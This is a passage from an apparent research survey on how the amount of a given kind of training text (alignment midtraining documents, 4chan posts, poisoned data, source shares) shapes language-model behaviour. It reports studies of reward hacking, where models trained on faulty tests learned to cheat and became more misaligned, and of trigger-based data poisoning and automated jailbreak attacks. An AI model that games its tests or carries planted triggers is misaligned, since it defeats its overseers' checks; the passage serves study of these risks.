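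Only the profit model strongly resisted the opposing examples. Baines and colleagues write that these examples reversed the preference in both directions, but the profit model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38%. Its control chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time after the same fine-tuning. No one has tested whether a larger dose of profit documents would increase the resistance, because the researchers trained the 1-billion-token model only on charter documents.

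The 164 examples can also replace the documents. In the 27-billion-parameter controls, a 2% share of charter examples raised the charter rate to 79–85%. The same model reached 75% with 190 million tokens of charter documents and ambiguous examples.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* gives three different sizes for this opposing dose: 45,000 tokens in a figure caption, 80,000 in the introduction and 180,000 in an appendix. It does not explain the difference. The dose consists of 164 examples of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, or between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens in total. That range fits the two higher figures, but 45,000 is slightly too low for a single pass. Whichever figure is correct, the opposing dose is less than 0.1% of 190 million tokens. In this stage the model learned only from the answers, which make up about 2% of each example, so the effective dose is only about 1,000 to 4,000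 tokens.

The result is less strange than the token counts suggest, because examples of the task and documents about it affect training differently. The ambiguous examples contain no evidence for either motivation. When 164 examples favour profit, choosing the cheapest crew gives the correct answer for all 8,192 examples, while following the charter gives the wrong answer for 164. Training can therefore reduce errors by favouring the profit rule, which it couldn't do when every example was ambiguous. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the effect of midtraining also disappeared in a run where neither rule fitted all the examples. In that run, 10% favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous.

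With the opposing examples, the charter model became sensitive to price and chose the charter's crew less often as the extra cost rose. Ordinary questioning would not have revealed this change. The charter models with and without the opposing examples recalled the charter equally well, mentioned its rules about equally often when asked only how they would choose a crew, and favoured rules over profit at similar rates in general questions.

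### Rules that appear only in the documents

Developers can't demonstrate every behaviour they want in post-training, and hope midtraining documents will fill the gaps. To test this, Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents covering all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that all favoured the charter, but whose answers depended on only five of the rules.

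Models trained with and without charter documents learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On the other two rules, 190 million tokens of charter documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

About half of the charter documents work through a specific case, such as a memo that compares four crews and names the right one. The other half describe the rules and their purpose without reaching a decision. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with descriptions of equal length, the gain shrank. They report a reduction "by a factor of 0.73" in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma, which could mean either the fraction of the gain that was lost or the fraction that remained. GLM-4.5-Air's rate would be about 28% under the first reading and about 44% under the second.

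A simpler comparison used the 12-billion-parameter model and ambiguous examples. The model chose the charter's crew 65% of the time with 50 million tokens of the usual documents, 37% with 50 million tokens of descriptions without worked cases, and 22% in the control. Just 5 million tokens of the usual documents had produced about the same rate (39%) as the 50 million tokens of descriptions. Removing the worked cases from the profit documents made almost no difference, perhaps because the cheapest crew is easier to identify from a description than the charter's crew.

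A second invented subject, a programming language called Python 4, allowed a direct test of the effect of model size. Its rules include ending every statement with two semicolons and writing logical operators in capitals. One set of models trained on 40 million tokens of Python 4 documents regardless of size, while another trained on a dose roughly proportional to each model's number of parameters. The table shows how often the models in both sets used four rules that none of the later coding examples demonstrated.

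| Model | Document tokens | Before coding examples | After 256 | After 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 22 million | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 40 million | 39% | 41% | 8% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 40 million | 49% | 46% | 26% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 56 million | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40 million | 41% | 28% | 11% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 75% | 68% | 50% |

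With a dose of 40 million tokens, the largest model used the rules no more often than the smallest. Giving the largest model five times the dose nearly doubled its rate of rule use before it trained on the coding examples, and made the rate almost five times as high after 1,024 of them. Unlike in the dispatch task, a larger dose helped preserve the behavior through later training, possibly because the coding examples never contradicted the four rules.

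### Reinforcement learning in place of examples

The kind of post-training also affected the result. For this comparison, Baines and colleagues added the parameter changes from midtraining a base model to the finished, public version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the charter documents gave an advantage over the control of 34 percentage points according to the paper's text, or 20 in its full table of results. After reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

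When the models could reason in writing before answering, the charter documents already had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning, which reduced it slightly. The charter model sometimes quoted the midtraining documents word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew anyway, so it still had the information but no longer based its choice on it.

### When the other examples agree with the documents

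In the dispatch experiment, 98% of the examples neither supported nor opposed the charter, and the other 2% opposed it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) covers a more favourable case. Li and colleagues trained models on documents about a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its models should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of behaviour that follows the spec.

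Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues released and confirmed the main result. Qwen2.5-32B had a misalignment score of 0.67 in simulated agent tasks before this training, 0.48 after fine-tuning alone, and 0.03 after midtraining and fine-tuning. For Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.14, and adding midtraining lowered it only slightly more, to 0.11.

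They then trained their own versions and replaced some of the roughly 10,000 fine-tuning answers with answers that violate the spec. With 2% opposing answers, the score of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.06 to 0.31 with midtraining, and from 0.44 to 0.65 without it. Midtraining therefore kept a clear advantage at a dose that had nearly erased it in the dispatch task. At 20%, the midtrained model's score was 0.67, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its starting level only at 80%.

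Li and colleagues reported a flatter curve, which suggested that midtraining made models robust to opposing answers. But their curve for Qwen2.5-32B starts at a score of about 0.50 with no opposing answers, which leaves it little room to rise. Another figure in the same paper gives a score of 0.05 for the same condition, and both the released model and the retrained one match that lower score.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues tests whether documents change what a model learns from later examples. The documents connect a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and the fine-tuning examples favour cream cheese. If the documents work as intended, fine-tuning on cream cheese should make the model care more about affordability or America in general. But the documents might also do this by themselves. To isolate the combined effect, Baines and colleagues calculated

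combined effect = T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is the strength of the general attitude after each kind of training. The result is zero if the documents and the examples each contribute separately. Across six models and two attitudes, it was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The model with the largest combined effect for affordability (0.199) had almost none for America (0.010). Each case rests on one training run, so some of this inconsistency may be chance.

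### Results at a single dose

Other midtraining studies have used a single dose, so they can show whether a given amount of text has an effect, but not how the effect changes with the amount. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests the documents written by Tice and colleagues. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misbehaving AI, without mixing in ordinary text. A third model skipped this stage. All three were about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

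On the two-option questions of Tice and colleagues, the models ranked as expected: those trained on aligned documents scored best and those trained on misaligned documents scored worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the baseline, and the two kinds produced similar scores on most tests. When the models acted as agents, the three average scores did not differ significantly.

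OpenAI calls these early negative results. Its researchers suggest that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, which would explain why documents about misbehaving AI sometimes helped. They also say that 340 million tokens may be too few. A much smaller dose had a large effect in the dispatch curves, which makes the small dose a less convincing explanation. But the dispatch tests closely matched the documents, and a dose that is enough for one specific job may be too small to change behaviour in unrelated situations.

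Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. As Baines and colleagues summarise it, documents about the constitution for Anthropic's models improved behaviour in agent tasks that differed from those in training, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Their summary gives no dose, so the result can't be compared by dose with the dispatch curves.

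*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports the smallest of these doses, about 5 million tokens of documents. The model trained on them scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for the model trained on question-and-answer pairs. This advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 instructions unrelated to animals. The dispatch documents began to show an effect at the same dose in the 12-billion-parameter model, although the model here has 8 billion parameters and a different training recipe. The study did not scale either the documents or the instructions, so the larger question of how their ratio affects the result remains untested.

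In *Shallow Beliefs*, also from September 2026, a much larger dose of 200 million tokens failed in a different way. The model adopted the documents' favourable view of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a training task, and expressed it in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and when challenged in debates. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which taught the model to cheat.

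The four cheating models that had trained on the documents became more misaligned than the five that had not, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. Using a prompt that described cheating as acceptable during the same training prevented the misalignment. The documents therefore changed what the model claimed to believe, but did not change what it learned from cheating in the way the researchers intended.

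Another test in the same study suggests that the dose was not the only problem. When documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, models that learned to cheat then adopted those positions. The researchers conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override one the model already has, in this case between cheating and misbehaviour in general. The dispatch task is the easier case, because its charter is invented and the model has little to unlearn. Its dose curves may therefore underestimate how much text a developer would need to change an association already established in pretraining.

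## Raising the share of toxic or corrupted text

Most of the experiments described so far planted a small amount of text and tested for a particular effect. Two other studies made unwanted text a larger share of the corpus, up to a quarter in one case, and measured the model's general behaviour. One measured how toxic the model's writing is, and the other measured how well the model predicts ordinary text. In both, the dose-response curve depends on when the researchers measure it.

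### Forum posts from 0% to 25%

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, with C4, a collection of web pages filtered to remove toxic text. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters with 4chan shares from 0% to 25%, in steps of 5 percentage points, using two random seeds for each. They kept the amount of clean text fixed, so the total rose from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. A loss of clean text therefore can't explain the results, but the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer.

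To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which contains harmless and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. An automatic classifier rated the continuations from 0 to 100.

The toxicity of the base models rose as the share of 4chan text increased from 0% to 20%. At 10%, toxicity was 8 points higher than at 0% on ToxiGen and 15 points higher on Real Toxicity Prompts.

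Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. For steering, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate toxic from harmless statements using the output of each attention head (a component that combines information from earlier tokens). They picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' output in the harmless direction. The table shows toxicity on ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if the method damages the model's general ability.

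| Treatment | No 4chan text: toxicity | Loss | 10% 4chan text: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 3.23 |

With every treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the clean one. But medium and strong steering also damaged it more, so comparing the two models at the same steering strength is somewhat unfair. Medium steering leaves the 4chan model with about the same loss as strong steering leaves the clean model (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

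### Where the benefit peaks

With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 4chan share of 10%. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues found a similar U-shaped curve when they used supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization instead of steering. The next table shows toxicity on ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts for these two methods.

| Share of 4chan text | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization |
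|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 / 28.0 | 38.9 / 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 / 26.2 | 33.9 / 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 / 25.8 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 / 25.8 | 26.9 / 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 / 26.4 | 29.3 / 16.0 |

The benefit is large with preference optimization. With fine-tuning it is at most about 2 points, which could be variation between runs. In both columns the scores are lowest at 10% or 15%. At 20% the benefit is smaller, but the scores are still below those at zero.

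Adding 4chan text can raise or lower toxicity, depending on the training stage at which researchers measure it. Increasing the share of 4chan text from zero to 10% raises ToxiGen toxicity by 8.1 points in the base models but lowers it by 11.4 points after preference optimization. Two teams that each tested only one of these stages would therefore disagree about whether developers should include the forum posts.

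Li and colleagues describe 10% as the best share for their small models and corpus, and advise developers to find their own best share by experiment. The added text had little effect on general ability. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens, MMLU accuracy ranged only from 31.2% to 32.8%.

They also tested the models against an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained with 10% 4chan text. The difference of 15 requests could easily be chance.

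### A cleaner representation of toxicity

Li and colleagues' explanation assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A network has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and a rare concept may share most of its direction with unrelated ones. Suppressing toxicity would then disturb those other concepts. More examples of toxic text might give toxicity a more distinct direction, which post-training could suppress with less effect on other concepts.

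They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. To test the idea, they trained a tiny transformer with 4 internal dimensions on 12 repeating sequences, each of which counts as a concept. Even a perfectly even arrangement of 12 directions in 4 dimensions has an entanglement of 0.43, and well-represented sequences had about 0.8. Sequences that were rare in the training data started higher and approached 0.8 as the researchers added more examples of them.

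In the language models, the evidence is less direct. Probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The 4chan model also had more attention heads with unusually accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues counted about 11 toxic items among the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction in the 4chan model, and 6 in the clean model.

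These results show that the 4chan model distinguishes toxic text better, but not that its toxicity direction overlaps less with other concepts. Steering along a direction with less overlap should raise the loss less, but in the first table, strong steering raised it by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the clean one. The same nominal strength may shift one model more than the other, which would complicate this comparison. The probes also compare only the two extreme doses, so they can't explain why the benefit peaks at 10% to 15%.

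Forum posts differ from filtered web pages in style, length and vocabulary as well as toxicity. Li and colleagues did not train a model on harmless forum posts, so some of the benefit might come from more varied text.

### Evidence for filtering

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes a control of this kind. The study trained models on a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the toxic content itself must have contributed to the bias. The researchers measured these effects during pretraining, the stage at which Li and colleagues also found that toxic text made models worse.

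*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) presents a way to remove toxicity from a corpus while preserving its meaning. Training on the cleaned text made models substantially less toxic, slightly worsened their writing, and had a negligible effect on other tasks. To choose between cleaning the corpus and adding toxic text to it, a developer would need to compare both kinds of model after the same post-training.

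Tice and colleagues found that misaligned documents also lowered misalignment after post-training, but only when the documents appeared throughout training. They suggest combining the approaches by adding examples of good behaviour, putting existing discussions of misalignment in a new context, and filtering out especially harmful material.

The argument for keeping bad data may not extend to dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering out text about biological threats produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to retrain for misuse. The researchers suspect filtering works here because precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can pick up toxicity from many kinds of text.

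### The cost of corrupted text

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (September 2026) measures general damage, which a backdoor is meant to avoid, as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

Δ(e) = P_poisoned(e) / P_clean − 1

where e is the poisoned share of training tokens. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05. Both models have the same design and train on the same total number of tokens, so a model with 10% poison also trains on 10% less clean text.

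The researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on C4. Their poisoned documents were conversations in which a trigger is followed by random characters or by French text. The results roughly followed the fractional power law mentioned earlier,

Δ(e) ≈ C × e^a

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope a and an intercept set by C. At the end of training, the slope and intercept were higher in larger models. However, the largest model was trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice the number the paper's formula gives for a model of that size, so training length may account for part of the difference.

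The simplest theory predicts a slope of 2 rather than a fractional one. If the training loss is a smooth function of the parameters, a small share e of poison moves the best parameters by an amount proportional to e. Near its minimum, the loss on clean text rises with the square of that movement, so Δ should be proportional to e².

### A regression model with two exponents

To find out what could produce other exponents, the researchers exactly solved a simpler problem, a linear regression with many weights in which each training example carries information about only one weight. The probability that a clean example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more very large examples. Poisoned examples have shifted labels. The method caps each example's influence at τ. Raising τ preserves more information from large clean examples but also lets poisoned examples do more damage.

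The best cap balances these two sources of error. The table gives the result for two regimes, where K, C₀, A and B are constants.

| Amount of data | Error | Best cap grows as | Smallest error grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples per weight | K × τ^(−q) + C₀ × e × τ² | e^(−1/(q+2)) | e^(q/(q+2)) |
| Very many examples per weight | (A × τ^(−(q−1)) + B × e × τ)² | e^(−1/q) | e^(2−2/q) |

With few examples per weight, a single poisoned example can badly distort the weight it affects. The poison rate e then determines how many weights are hit, so the damage is proportional to e. With many examples per weight, every weight receives some poison, but the clean examples dilute it. The error in each weight is then proportional to e, and the damage is proportional to e². The optimal cap lowers both exponents because it changes with the poison rate.

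For example, when q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 with few examples per weight and 1 with many. Reducing the poison from 1% to 0.01% of the data would cut the damage 10-fold in the first regime and 100-fold in the second, compared with 10,000-fold under the e² rule. The researchers' simulations matched both exponents and showed that the exponent shifts gradually from one to the other as the amount of data changes.

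### How the curve drifts during training

Language-model training has no explicit cap, but the researchers argue that stopping after a finite time acts like one. Training quickly adjusts the combinations of parameters that strongly affect the loss and slowly adjusts those that barely affect it. A small amount of poisoned data can move these slow combinations a long way, so its influence grows as training reaches more of them. Meanwhile, the model has less left to learn from the clean data.

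The damage at any point in training is a sum of terms, some proportional to e and one proportional to e². Some of the terms proportional to e fade with training while the e² term grows, so both the slope and the intercept can change. In an invented example, suppose the damage is e + e² at an early checkpoint and e + 20e² at a later one. Increasing the poison from 1% to 10% multiplies the damage by 11 at the early checkpoint and by 25 at the later one, giving log-log slopes of 1.04 and 1.40. Between the two checkpoints, the damage rises by about a fifth at 1% poison and nearly triples at 10%.

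For larger models, the theory gives an exponent that starts near 1 and rises during training towards

a = 2 − 2 / (2 + α)

under the paper's default assumptions. Here α describes how common the slow combinations are, with a smaller value meaning that more of them barely affect the loss. The researchers estimated α at about 0.33 in a model of 168 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. This gives a slope of about 1.14, so ten times as much poison would do about 14 times as much damage. The figure is only an illustration, because the theory assigns small models to a different pattern.

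In that pattern, the slope starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The explanation for this fall is less convincing. In the theory, the slope of 0 comes from evaluating each dose at a different time, later for lower doses, whereas the experiments compare all doses after equal training. At a single checkpoint, the sum of two harmful contributions proportional to e and e² always has a slope between 1 and 2, so something else must produce slopes below 1. The regression model does allow such slopes when there are few examples per weight, but the researchers base their account of language models on the case with many.

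They describe this mechanism as plausible but dependent on several untested assumptions. The drift itself was measured, and it limits what an experimenter can learn from a single curve. Comparing slopes from two studies requires models at a similar stage of training, and predicting the damage in a longer run requires curves from several checkpoints. The power law may also break down at very low poison rates, where the regression model switches to its other exponent, so it is a poor guide to the damage from a few hundred documents in a commercial corpus.

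## Shares of whole data sources and the laws fitted to them

Developers also have to decide how much of each source to include in a pretraining corpus, which usually combines web pages with code, encyclopedia articles, books and scientific papers. To choose the proportions, researchers train models on different mixes and compare the models' loss, which is their prediction error on held-out text. The design is the same as before, but the dose is the share of the corpus that comes from a whole source, often tens of percent.

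### A dose that displaces other text

The shares of all sources in a corpus sum to one:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M = 1

where r_j is the share of source j and M is the number of sources. No one can raise a single share and leave the rest alone. Suppose a corpus is 70% web pages, 20% code and 10% encyclopedia articles, and an experimenter raises code to 30%. If the extra code replaces only web pages, the new mix is 60/30/10. If it replaces the other two sources in proportion, the mix is 61.25/30/8.75. Both runs have the same dose of code, but their results may differ if encyclopedia articles matter for the test.

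Researchers who study whole data sources usually keep the length of training fixed and treat the loss as a function of all the sources' shares.

### Deriving an exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for such a function, starting with two sources. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on GitHub code and Pile-CC, the part of the Pile that consists of web pages. Code made up 25% to 75% of the mix, and each run had 30 billion tokens. When they subtracted a constant from the loss on one source, the logarithm of the remainder changed in a straight line with that source's share:

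ln(loss − c) = ln k + t × r

This is the same as

loss = c + k × exp(t × r)

Most scaling laws use powers instead of exponentials. But if the loss follows a power law that falls as a source's share grows, it becomes infinite at a share of zero. Real losses stay finite because a model trained without code, for example, can still predict code to some extent from what it learns from web pages.

With more than two sources, text from any of them can affect the loss on any other. Ye and colleagues added books and trained models on 32 mixes of the three sources. They fitted four candidate formulas to 24 of the mixes and tested them on the other eight. The one they chose was

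loss on source i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 × r₁ + t_i2 × r₂ + … + t_iM × r_M)

Its average error on the eight test mixes was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. A formula with a separate exponential for each source was about as accurate but needed seven parameters per loss instead of five.

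The constant c_i is the loss on source i that no change in the mix can remove, for a given model size and training length. The constant k_i scales the part of the loss that the mix does affect. Each t_ij measures how strongly text from source j affects the loss on source i, and Ye and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that source j helps.

However, because the shares sum to one, only the differences between the t values have a fixed meaning. Adding the same number to every t in the formula multiplies the exponential by a constant, and dividing k by that constant cancels this exactly. The predictions therefore stay the same, even if some of the t values change sign. If t_i1 is lower than t_i2, replacing some of source 2 with source 1 lowers the loss on source i.

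The formula also implies that the loss on any one source is lowest when the entire corpus comes from whichever source helps it most. A balanced mix is best only for a developer who cares about several kinds of text. The quantity to minimize is then a weighted average,

total loss = s₁ × (loss on source 1) + s₂ × (loss on source 2) + …

where the weights s reflect how much each kind of text matters. When the validation text doesn't divide neatly into known sources, Ye and colleagues treat it as a blend of hidden ones and estimate the weights along with the other parameters.

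### A worked example with two sources

Suppose a team trains three small models on invented mixes of code and web pages, with 25%, 50% and 75% code. Their losses on code are 1.552, 1.203 and 1.075. The first step up in code lowers the loss by 0.349 and the second by 0.128, which is about 0.37 times as much. So each extra quarter of code multiplies the removable part of the loss by about 0.37, and t is ln(0.37) / 0.25, or about −4. The size of the drops then gives k = 1.5 and c = 1.0. Because only differences between the t values matter, the team can set the one for web pages to zero:

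loss on code = 1.0 + 1.5 × exp(−4 × share of code)

Suppose the same procedure gives, for web pages,

loss on web pages = 2.5 + 1.0 × exp(−3 × share of web pages)

Three exact measurements are enough to determine three parameters. Real measurements are noisy, so researchers use more than three runs and have a program search for the parameters that best fit all the runs.

The table shows the predictions when the team gives code a weight of 30% and web pages a weight of 70%.

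| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web pages | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.500 | 2.550 | 2.535 |
| 25% | 1.552 | 2.605 | 2.289 |
| 41% | 1.291 | 2.670 | 2.257 |
| 50% | 1.203 | 2.723 | 2.267 |
| 75% | 1.075 | 2.972 | 2.403 |
| 100% | 1.027 | 3.500 | 2.758 |

The best mix is the one at which a little more code would help the code loss exactly as much as it hurts the web loss, after weighting:

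0.3 × 1.5 × 4 × exp(−4r) = 0.7 × 1.0 × 3 × exp(−3 × (1 − r))

The solution is r = 0.41, so the predicted best mix is 41% code and 59% web pages. With equal weights it would be 53% code. The curve is quite flat near its lowest point. Using 50% code instead of 41% raises the weighted loss by only about 0.5%, so a small error in the fitted formula can change the predicted best mix a lot while raising the loss only slightly.

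### From small models to a larger one

The mixing law's parameters apply to one model size and one length of training. Fitting them for a large model would take dozens of large training runs, which the law is meant to avoid. Ye and colleagues instead trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixes for 30 billion tokens. For each mix, they used one power law to predict the loss after longer training and another to predict the loss of a larger model. They then fitted the mixing law to these predicted losses.

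In separate checks, the first power law had an average error of 0.02 when the training of a 70-million-parameter model was extended from 30,000 to 100,000 steps. The second had an error of 0.003 in predicting the loss of the 410-million-parameter model from three smaller ones.

They used the whole procedure to choose a mix for a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. This model matched the final loss of one trained on the default mix after only 73% of the steps. Its final loss was as low as the default mix would have reached with 48% more training, although the 48% figure is an extrapolation. The predicted losses were somewhat lower than the measured ones, but they ranked the mixes correctly.

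Part of the difficulty is estimating the parameters. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aioli* that several existing methods amount to minimizing average loss under some assumed mixing law. They found that these methods gave inconsistent results because they set the parameters of their laws inaccurately. Their own method re-estimates the parameters and adjusts the mix during training.

### Predicting the ranking of mixes

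For *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of 1 million parameters, each for 1 billion tokens on a different mix of 17 sources from the Pile. They then fitted a regression, rather than a theoretical formula, to predict the loss on web pages from the 17 shares. They tried a linear version and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The fitted regression could score a million hypothetical mixes in under ten seconds of computing time, and they averaged the 100 best to get their recommended mix.

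This assumes what they call rank invariance, meaning that if one mix is better than another in a small model, it is also better in a large one. To test it, they trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, all with new mixes. The ranking predicted by the decision trees correlated at 0.97 with the actual ranking, and the linear version reached 0.88. The recommended mix gave a lower loss than any of the 64. Training the tiny models took about 2% of the computation needed to train one of the larger ones. Training more tiny models improved the predictions more than training each for longer.

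The advantage on practical tests was smaller. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the model trained on the recommended mix scored 47.3, compared with 46.8 for a model trained only on web pages and 45.1 for one trained on the mix that the Pile's creators chose by hand.

Ye and colleagues dispute rank invariance. They compared 20 mixes and found that at most 10 kept the same order across several model sizes, and at most 11 did across different lengths of training. The two results are less contradictory than they appear, because a correlation of 0.97 leaves room for many swaps between mixes of similar quality. Liu and colleagues also deliberately covered extreme mixes, and bad mixes are easy to tell from good ones at any scale. A tiny model may therefore be more reliable for ruling out poor mixes than for choosing among the best.

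Liu and colleagues also question whether simple laws describe mixing at all. They plotted the loss on each source against that source's share, using logarithmic axes. The points fell on a clean straight line for a collection of mathematics problems, but not for web pages and most other sources. This is a weak objection to the formula of Ye and colleagues, which doesn't predict a straight line on those axes. The formula also depends on every share, so a plot against one of the 17 shares would look scattered even if the formula were exactly right.

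### Adding model size and training tokens

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the mix, the model size and the amount of data into one formula. They extended the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In the simpler version, the mix adds one separate term:

loss = E + 1 / (C₁ × r₁^γ₁ + … + C_M × r_M^γ_M) + A / P^α + B / D^β

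Each source has its own constants C and γ. Because the shares appear in only one term, the mix that minimizes the loss is the same for every model size and amount of data. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that this amounts to *RegMix*'s assumption that the ranking of mixes does not change with scale.

The second version, which Shukor and colleagues call the joint law, drops this assumption. A and B become functions of the shares, so that some sources are more useful to large models or in long training runs:

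A = (a₁ × r₁ + … + a_M × r_M)^γ_A

B = (b₁ × r₁ + … + b_M × r_M)^γ_B

For seven sources, the simpler law has 19 parameters and the joint law has 33.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The simpler law's error ranged from 0.31% of the loss on C4 web pages to 4.45% on Wikipedia. The joint law reduced the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but increased the error on code from 1.17% to 2.51%. The simpler law was more accurate on five of the seven sources, but the joint law had a slightly lower average error (1.30% against 1.39%). These language-model results give no strong reason to prefer the joint law, in which the best mix changes with scale.

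A 1% error is larger than the difference between the results for 41% and 50% code in the worked example. If the law is wrong by the same amount for every mix, the predicted best mix stays the same. But an error that varies with the mix could change it, and only five mixes were tested across the two large models.

The table compares how far each group extrapolated.

| Work | Fitted on | Extrapolated to | Accuracy at the larger scale |
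|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 70–410 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Losses predicted slightly too low, correct ranking |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | Rank correlation of 0.97 |
| Shukor and colleagues | 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 4–46 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | Errors of 0.3% to 4.5%, depending on the source |

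*RegMix* covers by far the largest jump in model size, but it predicts only which mix is better. Shukor and colleagues predict the loss itself over a fivefold jump. Their small runs used about four times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter test run, although they later found that 10 to 20 mixes would have been enough to fit the law.

They also used the simpler law to choose a mix for 7-billion-parameter models. A mix chosen to minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small set of high-quality text used in post-training, gave an MMLU score of 37%, compared with 25% for the standard mix and 30% for equal shares. Random guessing would score 25%.

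Newer work mostly tries to extend such laws. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that Ye and colleagues' formula needs an additional dimension before it can be extrapolated to larger models. Its own law produced data mixes that improved benchmark scores in models with up to 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active for each token.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a law from theory instead. It assumes that sources share basic skills but differ in specialised ones, and that they compete for a model's limited capacity. Gu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their threshold for invented facts. In all four of the paper's experimental settings, the mixes chosen using its law gave lower perplexity than those chosen using the exponential law, *RegMix* or the simpler law of Shukor and colleagues.

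Developers already use regression for large open models. *Olmix* (2026) describes the method behind Olmo 3, which also trains a set of small models on different mixes. It notes that developers keep revising their sources while they work, and that repeating the whole procedure after each revision takes a lot of compute.

### When a small source has to repeat

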